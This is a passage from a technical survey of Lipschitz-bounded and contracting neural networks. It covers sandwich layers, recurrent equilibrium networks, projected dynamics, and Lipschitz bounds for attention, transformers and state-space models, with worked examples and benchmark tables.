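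|Δh|² − (4/‖W‖²) Σ Δwᵢ(Δvᵢ − Δwᵢ).

Slope restriction makes every term of the sum non-negative, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. The layer generalises the example u − 2·ReLU(u) = −|u|. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces the single number ‖W‖² with a separate scale for each neuron, which is less conservative when some columns of W are much smaller than others.

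Wang and Manchester's sandwich layer puts the activation between two matrices:

h_out = √2 AᵀΨσ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bh_in + b), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive scales. A version of the Cayley transform for rectangular matrices computes A and B from free parameters. With a single neuron, A = cos φ and B = sin φ satisfy the condition, and the layer's steepest slope is 2 sin φ cos φ = sin 2φ, which is at most 1.

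The general proof takes only a few lines. Let p be Ψ times the change in the activation's output. Slope restriction, with multipliers Ψ², gives |p|² ≤ √2 pᵀBΔh. The squared change in the layer's output is 2|Aᵀp|², and because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

2|Aᵀp|² = 2|p|² − 2|Bᵀp|² ≤ 2√2 pᵀBΔh − 2|Bᵀp|² = |Δh|² − |Δh − √2 Bᵀp|².

The right side is at most |Δh|², so the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

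When one sandwich layer follows another, the output matrix of the first merges with the input matrix of the second. The merged matrix can have a spectral norm above 1, but the bound still holds. Wang and Manchester prove that stacks of these layers represent exactly the networks that LipSDP certifies. For example, g(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(x − 1) has a LipSDP bound of 3, so a sandwich network with γ = 3 can represent it with two neurons. A two-neuron network whose layer norms multiply to 3 cannot represent g, because the product bound for g is at least 4 under any rescaling.

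Wang and Manchester compared the layers by fitting a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1. The best fit is as steep as the bound allows at each jump, so the bound is probably loose if a network stays well below it. The table gives the observed sensitivity as a percentage of the guaranteed bound, for networks with eight hidden layers and about 130,000 parameters.

| Guaranteed bound | Almost-orthogonal | Orthogonal | SLL | Sandwich |
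|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 72.8 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| 10 | 47.9 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 94.0 |

With a bound of 1, individual almost-orthogonal and orthogonal layers came within 1 per cent of their limits, so most of the networks' shortfall from the bound came from combining the layers. In the sandwich network, the product of the layers' spectral norms was 65.9, although the network's guaranteed Lipschitz constant was 1.

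The same construction works for convolutions that wrap around the edges of the image. A Fourier transform splits the large matrix of such a convolution into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform acts on each separately.

### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A recurrent network needs a guarantee over all time steps, which a limit on each matrix gives only crudely. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, parameterise the matrix test for recurrent networks directly. Their network, the REN, starts from the familiar combination of a linear system and activations,

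x⁺ = Ax + B₁w + B₂u,
y = C₂x + D₂₁w + D₂₂u,

with a bias in each equation, and adds connections between neurons within the same time step:

w = σ(D₁₁w + C₁x + D₁₂u + b).

Since w appears on both sides, the network has to solve this equation at every step. If D₁₁ has non-zero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so the network can compute the neurons in order. Every ordinary deep feedforward network is a special case of this acyclic version, with its layers' weight matrices placed below the diagonal of D₁₁.

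If D₁₁ is unrestricted, the equation may have no solution or more than one. For one ReLU neuron with D₁₁ = 2 and a remaining input of −1, both w = 0 and w = 1 satisfy w = ReLU(2w − 1). The equation has exactly one solution if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries makes all eigenvalues of 2Λ − ΛD₁₁ − D₁₁ᵀΛ positive. For a single neuron, this condition reduces to D₁₁ < 1.

The test for contraction contains products such as AᵀPA, in which unknown weights multiply the unknown storage matrix. To remove them, Revay and colleagues multiply the state equation by an invertible matrix E and the neurons' equation by Λ. They then treat F = EA, G = EB₁, K = ΛC₁ and N = ΛD₁₁ as the unknowns. The network is contracting if the matrix

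```
H =  |  E + Eᵀ − P       −Kᵀ         Fᵀ  |
     |     −K        2Λ − N − Nᵀ     Gᵀ  |
     |      F             G          P   |
```

has only positive eigenvalues. This is an LMI, and a constrained solver could enforce it during training, but only for small networks.

The construction starts with H instead of the weights. For any square matrix X, zᵀXᵀXz = |Xz|² is never negative, so H = XᵀX + εI has only positive eigenvalues if ε is a small positive number. The weights then come from the blocks of H. The bottom row gives F, G and P, and the first block of the middle row gives K. For the acyclic version, the diagonal of the central block is 2Λ, and the entries below it, with their signs reversed, are N. E is half the sum of the top left block and P, plus any matrix of the form Y − Yᵀ. Dividing out E and Λ gives the original weights.

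Take one state and one neuron, let X have rows (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and set ε = 0.1. Then H has rows (2.1, −1, 1), (−1, 2.1, 1) and (1, 1, 2.1). Reading off the blocks gives E = P = 2.1, Λ = 1.05 and F = G = K = 1, so the network is

x⁺ = 0.476x + 0.476σ(0.952x + …),

where the dots stand for the input and bias. The activation's slope lies between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies a state difference by a factor between 0.476 and 0.93. With ε = 0, the upper limit would be exactly 1. Any other numbers in X would give another contracting network.

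The input and output weights do not appear in H, so training can choose them freely. Revay and colleagues prove that every network built this way has a finite incremental ℓ2 gain, although it may be large. To guarantee a particular γ, they add another matrix to XᵀX + εI that depends on γ and on the input and output weights. The norm of the direct path D₂₂ must also be below γ. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (Zhang, Wang and Manchester, 2025) describes a variant, the BiLipREN, that also sets a lower limit on how much the output changes, so that a second stable network can recover the input from the output.

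### Tests on an aircraft and a circuit

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on measurements from an F16 fighter jet on the ground. A shaker on the wing vibrated the aircraft, and the networks had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. All networks had about 118,000 parameters. The test error is the norm of the prediction error divided by the norm of the true output. The results for acyclic RENs were:

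| Guaranteed gain bound | Observed sensitivity | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none fixed in advance | 91.0 | 16.2% |

For bounds up to 40, the observed sensitivity is within about 13 per cent of the bound, so these bounds are nearly tight. For a bound of 100, the gap is wider, either because the bound is looser or because the search missed the worst inputs.

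A bound of 10 almost doubles the test error. A structure with little damping responds strongly near its resonant frequencies, so a network with such a low gain may be unable to reproduce the aircraft's true response.

With a loose bound, the REN was slightly more accurate than an LSTM of the same size. The constrained networks were also far less sensitive to changes in the input. In one comparison using small worst-case input changes, the change in output was 980 times as large as the change in input for a plain recurrent network, 290 times for an LSTM, and 37 and 8.6 times for two RENs with fixed bounds. The connections within a time step also improved accuracy. The REN had an error of 16 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for a contracting network without these connections from the 2020 study by Revay and colleagues.

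The second test used a Wiener–Hammerstein circuit, in which a nonlinear element sits between two linear filters. Strong noise inside the circuit disturbed the training data but not the test data. Among networks with about 42,000 parameters, the REN again offered the best combination of accuracy and low sensitivity. Its observed sensitivity was typically about 1 per cent of the plain recurrent network's, compared with about 10 per cent on the F16 data.

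### A faster successor

Even an acyclic REN has to compute its neurons one after another, while graphics processors are fast because they do many calculations at once. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes the connections within a time step by setting D₁₁ = 0. It also replaces the single layer of activations with a feedforward network φ that has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, such as a stack of sandwich layers.

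The proof of contraction is a small-gain argument. Take two runs with the same input. The linear part is built so that a storage function V of the state difference satisfies

V⁺ − V < |Δw|² − |Δv|²

whenever the two runs differ, where v goes into φ and w comes out. Since φ cannot increase distances, |Δw| ≤ |Δv|, and V falls at every step. The XᵀX + εI trick again produces suitable linear weights, with an extra term for the weights that connect the linear part to φ.

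This condition uses only the Lipschitz constant of φ, whereas the REN's test uses the slope limits of every neuron. Barbara and colleagues argue that the missing information matters less than it seems, because training adjusts the linear part and φ together and so can learn the changes of coordinates that would otherwise be needed to tighten the test.

In experiments, R2DNs ran about 15 to 46 times faster than RENs with similar numbers of parameters. On the F16 task, a time step took 12.6 microseconds for the R2DN and 283 for the REN. The R2DN was slightly less accurate on that task and on classifying CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs) read pixel by pixel, but it was better at estimating the state of a simulated chemical process. All these networks were contracting but had no fixed gain bound. The version with a fixed bound also sets D₂₂ to zero, which may reduce accuracy when the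 bound is tight.

### Projecting the dynamics

Projection can also act on a network's output instead of its weights. Kojima and Okamoto (2022), in *Learning Deep Input-Output Stable Dynamics*, use this idea in continuous time, where networks f, G and h define

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, y = h(x).

They choose a storage function V in advance, such as V = ½|x|², and write ∇V for its gradient. The gain from u to y is at most γ if the Hamilton–Jacobi inequality holds at every state:

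J(x) = ∇Vᵀf + |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + ½|h|² ≤ 0.

The input changes V at the rate ∇VᵀGu, which is at most |Gᵀ∇V|²/(2γ²) + ½γ²|u|². The inequality then gives dV/dt ≤ ½γ²|u|² − ½|y|². Integrating over time bounds the output's energy by 2V(x(0)) plus γ² times the input's energy.

If J(x) is positive at some state, the simplest version of the method replaces f(x) with

f(x) − J(x)∇V/|∇V|².

This lowers J(x) to exactly 0 and changes f(x) as little as possible. The correction is part of the model, so training can compute gradients through it. A more general version also adjusts G and h.

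For example, if f = 0, G = 1 and h = x, the system is an integrator, which has no finite gain. With γ = 2 and V = ½x², the projection gives dx/dt = −0.625x + u, whose gain is 1.6. Choosing V = x² instead gives dx/dt = −0.5x + u, whose gain is exactly 2. The projection always enforces the bound, but a poor choice of V can exclude other systems that satisfy it.

V measures each trajectory's distance from rest, not the distance between two trajectories, so the guarantee does not limit the incremental gain. In one test, Kojima and Okamoto trained networks to imitate dx/dt = x(1 − x²) + u, which has stable resting states at 1 and −1, and measured V from the nearer one. Like the neuron tanh(2x + u), this system has no finite incremental gain, yet the method can represent it.

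Kojima and Okamoto's second test used a simulator of blood glucose and insulin. They trained the models on inputs no larger than 1, then tested them on inputs between 2 and 10. The output of an unconstrained network quickly diverged, while the projected network's output stayed bounded. The guarantee holds for the differential equation, but a computer simulates the equation in discrete steps. For this test, they reduced the step size from 1 to 0.01.

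Okamoto and Kojima (2024), in *Learning Deep Dissipative Dynamics*, extend the projection to dissipativity, which covers energy conservation as well as gain bounds. Luong and Moon (2026), in *Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, point out that converting a continuous-time model to discrete steps can destroy such properties. They build a deep recurrent network in discrete time that satisfies an incremental version of dissipativity for all values of its free parameters. Each training update takes time proportional to the cube of the number of neurons. By their rough estimate, a continuous-time method takes time proportional to the square of the number of neurons, multiplied by the number of times the equation solver calls the network. Ignoring constant factors, the discrete-time method is therefore faster only if the solver makes more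 calls than the network has neurons.

### Penalising a bound that is already tight

A penalty can work well if the bound it lowers is accurate. Kuang and colleagues designed an activation that makes even the product bound accurate. Their quadrature network replaces each number v with the pair (cos v, sin v), a point that moves along the unit circle at speed 1 as v changes. The activation therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and, unlike ReLU, no flat region where a neuron could be dead.

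Hidden layers also no longer need biases. A shifted wave such as sin(x + b) is a weighted sum of cos x and sin x, so the weights can produce any shift. For instance, sin(x) + sin(x + π) becomes 0·cos x + 0·sin x, and the product bound is 0, which matches the function's true Lipschitz constant. Each neuron's activation also has a trainable scale, which affects the function but not the bound.

Training minimises the loss plus μ times the product bound. It periodically multiplies μ by the current bound divided by the target, so μ grows while the bound is above the target and shrinks once the bound is below it. Since the product bound is always valid, any weights that meet the target give a network whose Lipschitz constant is at most the target.

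Kuang and colleagues compared this method with four layer types on MNIST. They also trained an ordinary ReLU network with the same penalty. The table shows the training loss for four of the ten bounds they tested:

| Method | Bound 10 | Bound 21.5 | Bound 46.4 | Bound 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost-orthogonal | 1.7 × 10⁻² | 2.1 × 10⁻³ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Convex potential | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
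| SLL | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Sandwich | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| ReLU with penalty | 3.3 × 10⁻³ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Quadrature with penalty | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The quadrature network had the lowest loss at seven of the ten bounds, and convex potential layers had the lowest at the three tightest. The ordinary ReLU network with a penalty was far behind at a bound of 10 but slightly ahead of the sandwich network at 100. A more elaborate bound therefore helped the ReLU network most when the limit was tight.

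These differences hardly affected the predictions. Every method had a test accuracy between 98.05 and 98.79 per cent at every bound, even though the training loss varied by a factor of about two million.

### What a constraint costs in accuracy

Limiting a classifier's Lipschitz constant does not by itself limit the labels it can assign. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, so any classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant can be rescaled to have a constant of 1 without changing its predictions. Louis Béthune and colleagues made this point in *Pay attention to your loss* (2022), where they argue against the belief that 1-Lipschitz networks are inherently worse classifiers.

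The constraint does limit the gap between scores. Suppose a score should be positive for one class and negative for the other, and two images from different classes are a distance d apart. With a Lipschitz constant of L, their scores differ by at most Ld, so they cannot both have the correct sign and a magnitude above Ld/2. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, keeps falling as correct scores grow in magnitude, so a tight bound raises the loss even if every image is classified correctly. This explains how the losses on MNIST could differ so much while the accuracies did not. The choice of loss also matters more under a tight bound, because not every example can have a large gap and the loss affects which ones do.

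Harder tasks than MNIST separate the methods more clearly. Wang and Manchester trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Among networks with 3 million parameters, test accuracy was 30.4 per cent with almost-orthogonal layers, 48.7 per cent with orthogonal layers and 54.2 per cent with sandwich layers. An SLL network reached 52.9 per cent with 41 million parameters. With a well-chosen bound, all types except the almost-orthogonal one were more accurate than an unconstrained convolutional network, so a moderate constraint can help a network generalise. Too small a bound reduced accuracy.

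When the output values themselves matter, rescaling can reduce accuracy. A network with a Lipschitz bound of 10 needs an input interval of at least 0.1 to rise from 0 to 1, so it cannot match a sudden jump. The rising errors on the F16 data are a practical example of this limitation.

Some of the cost comes from training and not from the constraint. Kuang and colleagues trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in a norm that training could adjust. They compared them with principal component analysis (PCA), the best linear method, which also has a constant of 1. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel on the training images, in thousandths:

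| Method | 8 numbers | 32 numbers | 128 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 37.87 | 17.24 | 4.29 |
| Sandwich | 42.01 | 19.10 | 7.77 |
| Convex potential | 37.87 | 17.25 | 4.27 |
| Quadrature with penalty | 33.37 | 13.28 | 3.38 |

The quadrature network's error was 12 to 24 per cent lower than PCA's across the five sizes tested. None of the other constrained networks beat PCA by as much as 1 per cent. A wide enough sandwich network can reproduce PCA on these images, because large biases keep its ReLUs switched on and make it linear. The sandwich network's higher error therefore shows that training failed to find better weights that the constraint permits.

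A network may also need a very large number of parameters to keep its Lipschitz constant low. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that, under broad conditions, this is true of networks that memorise noisy data. If a model with p parameters fits n examples of dimension d more closely than the noise in their labels should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of the order of √(nd/p). Halving this minimum takes four times as many parameters. The theorem does not rule out a small network with a low Lipschitz constant that learns the underlying pattern without fitting the noise.

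## Do transformers and state-space models have finite gains?

The networks with a built-in bound in the previous section consist of layers that each have a finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also contain attention layers, and standard attention has no finite constant. An attention layer takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ, called tokens, which stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. It gives every pair of tokens a score,

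sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀAᵀxⱼ,

and the softmax function turns the scores for token i into positive weights that add up to 1:

Pᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ).

The output at position i is the weighted average yᵢ = Σⱼ PᵢⱼVxⱼ. Training sets the matrices A and V. Models that generate text use masked attention, in which the average at position i includes only tokens 1 to i, so the layer is causal.

Each output is an average of the vectors Vxⱼ, so its length is at most ‖V‖ times that of the longest token. The ℓ∞ gain of attention is therefore ‖V‖ for any A.

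The ℓ2 gain of masked attention is infinite. Let A = V = 1, let the first token be a very large number M, and let the next n tokens all equal 2(log n)/M. Their score for the first token is 2 log n, so it gets about n² times the weight of any other token, and every output is close to M. The input's ℓ2 norm is about M and the output's is about M√n. Since n can be arbitrarily large, no single γ works for every sequence.

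### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention without limits on its input is not Lipschitz. A case with three tokens shows why. Take A = V = 1, no masking, and the tokens x, M and −M. The first output is

y₁ = (x·exp(x²) + M·exp(Mx) − M·exp(−Mx)) / (exp(x²) + exp(Mx) + exp(−Mx)).

At x = 0 all three weights are 1/3 and the output is 0. The derivative with respect to x is

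1/3 + 2M²/3,

which is 67 for M = 10 and 6,667 for M = 100. With M = 10, moving x from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0 to 5.76. Placing x last in the sequence gives the same result for masked attention.

The term 2M²/3 is the variance of the three tokens. Kim and colleagues' proof uses the same effect. A token at zero attends equally to all the others, so the slope of its output includes their variance, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding biases to the score calculation does not bound the slope. Kim and colleagues warn that training may become unstable when some tokens are near zero and others are large.

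Softmax does not amplify changes in its input, since Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is 1/2. The attention scores can amplify changes because each score is a product of two tokens, so a change in one token affects the score in proportion to the size of the other.

A transformer's output can vary continuously with its input even if its Lipschitz constant is infinite. In *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data*, Cole, Nelsen and Furuya (2026) prove that if the input tokens are drawn from a distribution whose tails fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's, the output distribution has such tails too, which is a statistical counterpart of BIBO stability. They also prove that, on suitable sets of these distributions, the transformer is Hölder continuous: the change in output is at most a constant times a power of the change in input. If that power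 is 1/2, an input change of 0.0001 can produce an output change of the order of 0.01. The output change shrinks to zero with the input change, but the ratio of the two can grow without limit, as it does for the neuron tanh(x + u).

### Bounds for tokens of limited size

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if no token is longer than some radius R. For masked attention on n tokens, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the constant is at most

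√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

Without masking, n + 1 in the formula becomes 4n + 1. The formula measures change by Euclidean length over the whole sequence, so in the masked case it bounds the incremental ℓ2 gain over n steps. The bound grows like √n because many tokens can attend to the same one. If that token changes by d and n outputs copy it, the total change is d√n. For several attention heads in parallel, the bounds add up.

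A different formula avoids the dependence on n. Using calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues, Castin and colleagues bound unmasked attention by

‖V‖(1 + 3‖A‖R²) exp(2‖A‖R²).

They state the same formula for masked attention, but it is slightly too small in that case. When A = 0 and V = 1, the formula gives 1, and masked attention outputs the running average of the tokens. Changing only the first of two tokens by 1 changes the outputs by 1 and 1/2, so the ℓ2 norm of the output change is about 1.12 times that of the input change. Doubling the formula makes it valid for the ℓ2 norm, because no attention weight exceeds exp(2‖A‖R²) times its value in a plain average and, by Hardy's inequality, taking running averages at most doubles a sequence's ℓ2 norm.

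The incremental ℓ∞ gain is much smaller. If every token changes by at most a small amount d, the vectors Vxⱼ change by at most ‖V‖d. The changes in token i and token j also change the scores, and each of these two effects moves the average by at most ‖V‖‖A‖R²d, because tokens in a ball of radius R have a variance of at most R². The incremental ℓ∞ gain is therefore at most ‖V‖(1 + 2‖A‖R²) for any sequence length.

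For masked attention with ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, the three bounds are:

| Bound | R = 1 | R = 2 | R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental ℓ2 gain, 1,000 tokens | 77 | 226 | 5,480 |
| Incremental ℓ2 gain, any length | 59 | 77,505 | 4 × 10⁸⁹ |
| Incremental ℓ∞ gain, any length | 3 | 9 | 201 |

At R = 2, the formula that depends on length gives the smaller ℓ2 bound up to about 118 million tokens.

In the last column, the weight that output t gives to the first token can stay near 1 until t approaches exp(200), or about 10⁸⁷, and must then decay like 1/t. A single attention layer can thus recall an old token almost perfectly with an incremental ℓ∞ gain of at most 201. For a contracting recurrent network with the same memory, the simple bound b/(1 − ρ) would have to be astronomically large.

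The constant does grow with √n for worst-case inputs. For unmasked attention with V equal to the identity, Castin and colleagues prove that it is at least ½√(n − 1) as long as n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), where γ depends on the eigenvalues of A. In the pretrained language models BERT and GPT-2, γR² is between about 100 and 1,000, so the condition holds for any practical length. The proof uses inputs made of one token and n − 1 copies of another. At n copies of a single token, by contrast, the local constant is 1 for any n.

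Ordinary text lies in between. Castin and colleagues measured the steepest local slope of single layers on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the slope grew roughly as n^(1/4), where n is the number of tokens, so it roughly doubled when the text was 16 times as long. In the pretrained GPT-2 it could grow faster than √n, apparently because longer texts had larger token vectors.

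The gain of attention also depends on how the attention weights are spread over the tokens. At weights p, the Jacobian of softmax is diag(p) − ppᵀ. Its norm is 1/n if n ≥ 2 tokens share the attention equally, and 0 if one token gets all of it. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) uses such estimates to derive a tighter local bound for attention and a training penalty that lowers the bound.

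### What normalisation layers contribute

In most transformers, normalisation layers set the radius R. A common type, RMSNorm, divides each token by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies the result by trained scales. If the scales are 1 and a token has 768 entries, its length becomes √768 ≈ 27.7. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a trained offset. In both cases R depends only on trained parameters.

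Normalisation can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input. RMSNorm places a tiny token and its negative on opposite sides of the sphere, even though the two inputs are almost the same. Cole and colleagues leave normalisation out of their analysis because it breaks continuity, whereas *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) counts LayerNorm among the Lipschitz layers. The difference depends on whether the normalisation includes ε, a small constant that most software adds under the square root. With ε, RMSNorm with scales of 1 has a Lipschitz constant of 1/√ε, which is about 316 for the common choice ε = 10⁻⁵. For tokens whose root mean square is near 1, the slope is only about 1.

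A transformer with ε above zero therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant for any fixed sequence length, provided its other layers do, but the bound is very large. With ‖A‖ = ‖V‖ = 1, 1,000 tokens and R = 27.7, the bound for masked attention is about 42,000. Multiplying by 316 gives 13 million per layer, and twelve such layers give about 10⁸⁵. This calculation assumes the worst case in every layer for both attention and normalisation, which is steepest for tokens near zero.

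### Attention layers with a built-in bound

Kim and colleagues replaced the product in the score with a negative squared distance, −|W(xᵢ − xⱼ)|² up to a constant factor. In the three-token example with W = 1, the slope at x = 0 becomes

(1 + 4M² exp(−M²)) / (1 + 2 exp(−M²)),

which never exceeds 1.65 and is almost exactly 1 at M = 10, because distant tokens get hardly any weight. This L2 attention is Lipschitz without any limit on the tokens. The bound on its Euclidean constant still grows like √n log n.

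Sinkhorn attention stops the bound from growing with sequence length. It rescales the attention weights until every row and every column of the weight matrix sums to 1. The spectral norm of a matrix with no negative entries is at most the square root of the product of its largest row sum and its largest column sum. Softmax fixes the row sums at 1 but lets a column sum reach n, the number of tokens, so the norm can be as large as √n. With Sinkhorn weights the norm is at most 1, so averaging cannot amplify a change. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* gives a length-independent bound for such heads, with a factor of 1 + 2B·exp(4B) for a constant B, which is about 110 at B = 1. If a sigmoid gate multiplies each head's output, the bound gains a term for the change in the gate times the size of the output, as in gated recurrent networks.

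This method does not suit causal models. Under masking, the first token can attend only to itself, which uses up all the attention weight it may receive. The second token can then attend only to itself, and so on, so no token would attend to another.

Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, subtract the average instead of adding it:

y = x − η Σⱼ PⱼAxⱼ,

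where x is the token that attends, called the query, and the xⱼ form its context. With the context fixed, the sum is the gradient of a convex function of x. Its slope matrix is the covariance of the vectors Axⱼ, whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and the largest possible |Axⱼ|². If η is at most 2 divided by that maximum, the slope of the whole layer lies between −1 and 1 in every direction. For the fixed context 0, 10 and −10 with A = 1 and η = 0.02, the slope at x = 0 is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7 = −0.33. The convex potential layer from the previous section relies on the same cancellation.

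Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers with these layers can approximate any scalar function that satisfies the same kind of limits, for tokens in a bounded set. The constant of 1 applies only to changes in the query. For changes in the context, the constant is finite but can be larger. The permitted η also depends on the set of tokens that can reach each layer, and this set is hard to estimate in a deep network. Furuya and colleagues describe another 2026 design, by anonymous researchers, that makes the whole self-attention layer 1-Lipschitz by computing its steps with proximal maps, each of which solves a small optimisation problem.

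### Training a whole transformer under a bound

*LipsFormer* (2023), an early attempt at a Lipschitz transformer, reached 82.7 per cent accuracy on the ImageNet photographs. It trained smoothly without warm-up, the period of small learning rates that usually starts transformer training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues point out in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) that LipsFormer does not constrain the weight matrices during training, so it cannot guarantee a bound chosen in advance.

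Newhouse and colleagues limit the norm of every weight matrix after each training step and remove normalisation. They divide the attention scores by the dimension d instead of the usual √d. Attention then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inputs have norm 1, where the norm is the largest root mean square of any token. In a standard residual connection, adding the output of a block with constant 1 to its input can double the Lipschitz constant, giving up to 17 million after 24 blocks. They instead take a weighted average of the input and the block's output, which keeps the constant at 1.

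The bound for a trained network is computed by first limiting how large the activations in each layer can become, since attention's constant depends on this, and then combining the blocks' constants from input to output. The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens in validation text that the model predicts correctly.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
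|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Matrix norms up to 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| Matrix norms up to 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Matrix norms up to 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

The Lipschitz bound of 10 cut accuracy almost in half and raised perplexity from 27 to 156. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and four times as much training text. On the much easier task of modelling Shakespeare's text, a model with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 had a lower validation loss than a published baseline (1.29 against 1.47), though the baseline may have been poorly tuned.

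A bound of 10²⁶⁴ guarantees an output change below 1 only for input changes below 10⁻²⁶⁴. The smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so input changes that small can't be represented. For any change large enough to represent, the limits on the activations already constrain the output more tightly than this bound does.

The bound also doesn't show that the network is very sensitive. A factor of 10¹¹ in each of 24 blocks would produce it, even if no input could trigger the worst case of every block at once. Newhouse and colleagues suggest that the bound is loose because the largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160. This evidence is indirect, since a chaotic tanh network is sensitive and has small activations too. The small activations do matter for the attention layers, because the constants computed for those layers assume the largest activations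 that the weights allow. A search for sensitive inputs would test directly whether the bound is loose.

The weight limits also allowed the models to train stably without normalisation, whereas the same model without the limits diverged. Newhouse and colleagues hope that the small activations will allow arithmetic with fewer digits.

### When the inputs are words

A language model's input is a sequence of words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary, each of which a table maps to a vector called its embedding. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, note that such an input space is finite and therefore bounded. Text therefore cannot produce the arbitrarily large embeddings that make attention's slope unbounded. Every function on a finite set of texts has a finite Lipschitz constant, at most the largest difference between two outputs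 divided by the smallest distance between two different inputs, so for text only the size of the constant is informative.

Text also cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. If the embeddings of two words are 0.5 apart, a bound of L means that swapping one for the other changes the output by at most 0.5L. The bound is useful only if L is small, but a small L can conflict with the task. For example, adding or removing "not" may reverse the correct answer, so one word has to change the output a lot.

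Embedding distance does not track the number of edits well. Inserting a word at the start of a text moves every later word one position along, so the token at almost every position changes. If each of 1,000 tokens changes by 0.5, the Euclidean distance is 15.8, about 32 times that of a single swap. Newhouse and colleagues use a different norm and limit the root mean square of each embedding to 1, so any two texts of the same length are at most 2 apart, even if they share no words. A Lipschitz bound of 10 then limits the root mean square of the change in the output scores to 20. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one score could still change by about 4,500 if the others stayed the same.

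A bound on embeddings applies directly where the input is continuous, as with images or sensor readings. It also applies to prompt tuning, which adapts a language model by training a few vectors that are placed before the text and need not match any word. Meyer and colleagues use the finite Lipschitz constant of transformers on bounded inputs to prove that the number of question-and-answer pairs a model can reliably learn this way grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

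### Linear state-space models

State-space models (SSMs) replace attention with linear recurrences, which take less computation on long sequences. A typical layer computes

h⁺ = Ah + Bd, z = Ch + Dd,

where d is its input and h its state. It then applies a memoryless nonlinear function μ to z and adds the result to d. If all eigenvalues of A have magnitudes below 1, the linear part, or core, has a finite gain, which is also its incremental gain.

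That gain can be very large. For h⁺ = 0.999h + d, it is 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000, by the same geometric series as for the filter with factor 0.9. Designers choose eigenvalues this close to 1 to give the state a long memory.

Testing a state-space model with a constant input can miss a large gain. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers, and each step rotates the pair by 90 degrees, multiplies it by 0.999, and adds the input. With a constant input, the state settles at about 0.71 times the input's size, but with an input that rotates in step with the state, it grows toward 1,000 times the input's size.

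If layer i has a core with gain γᵢ and a nonlinear function with Lipschitz constant ζᵢ, the layer has an incremental gain of at most 1 + γᵢζᵢ. The product of these factors bounds the gain of the whole stack. For six layers with γᵢ = 1,000 and ζᵢ = 1, the bound is about 10¹⁸.

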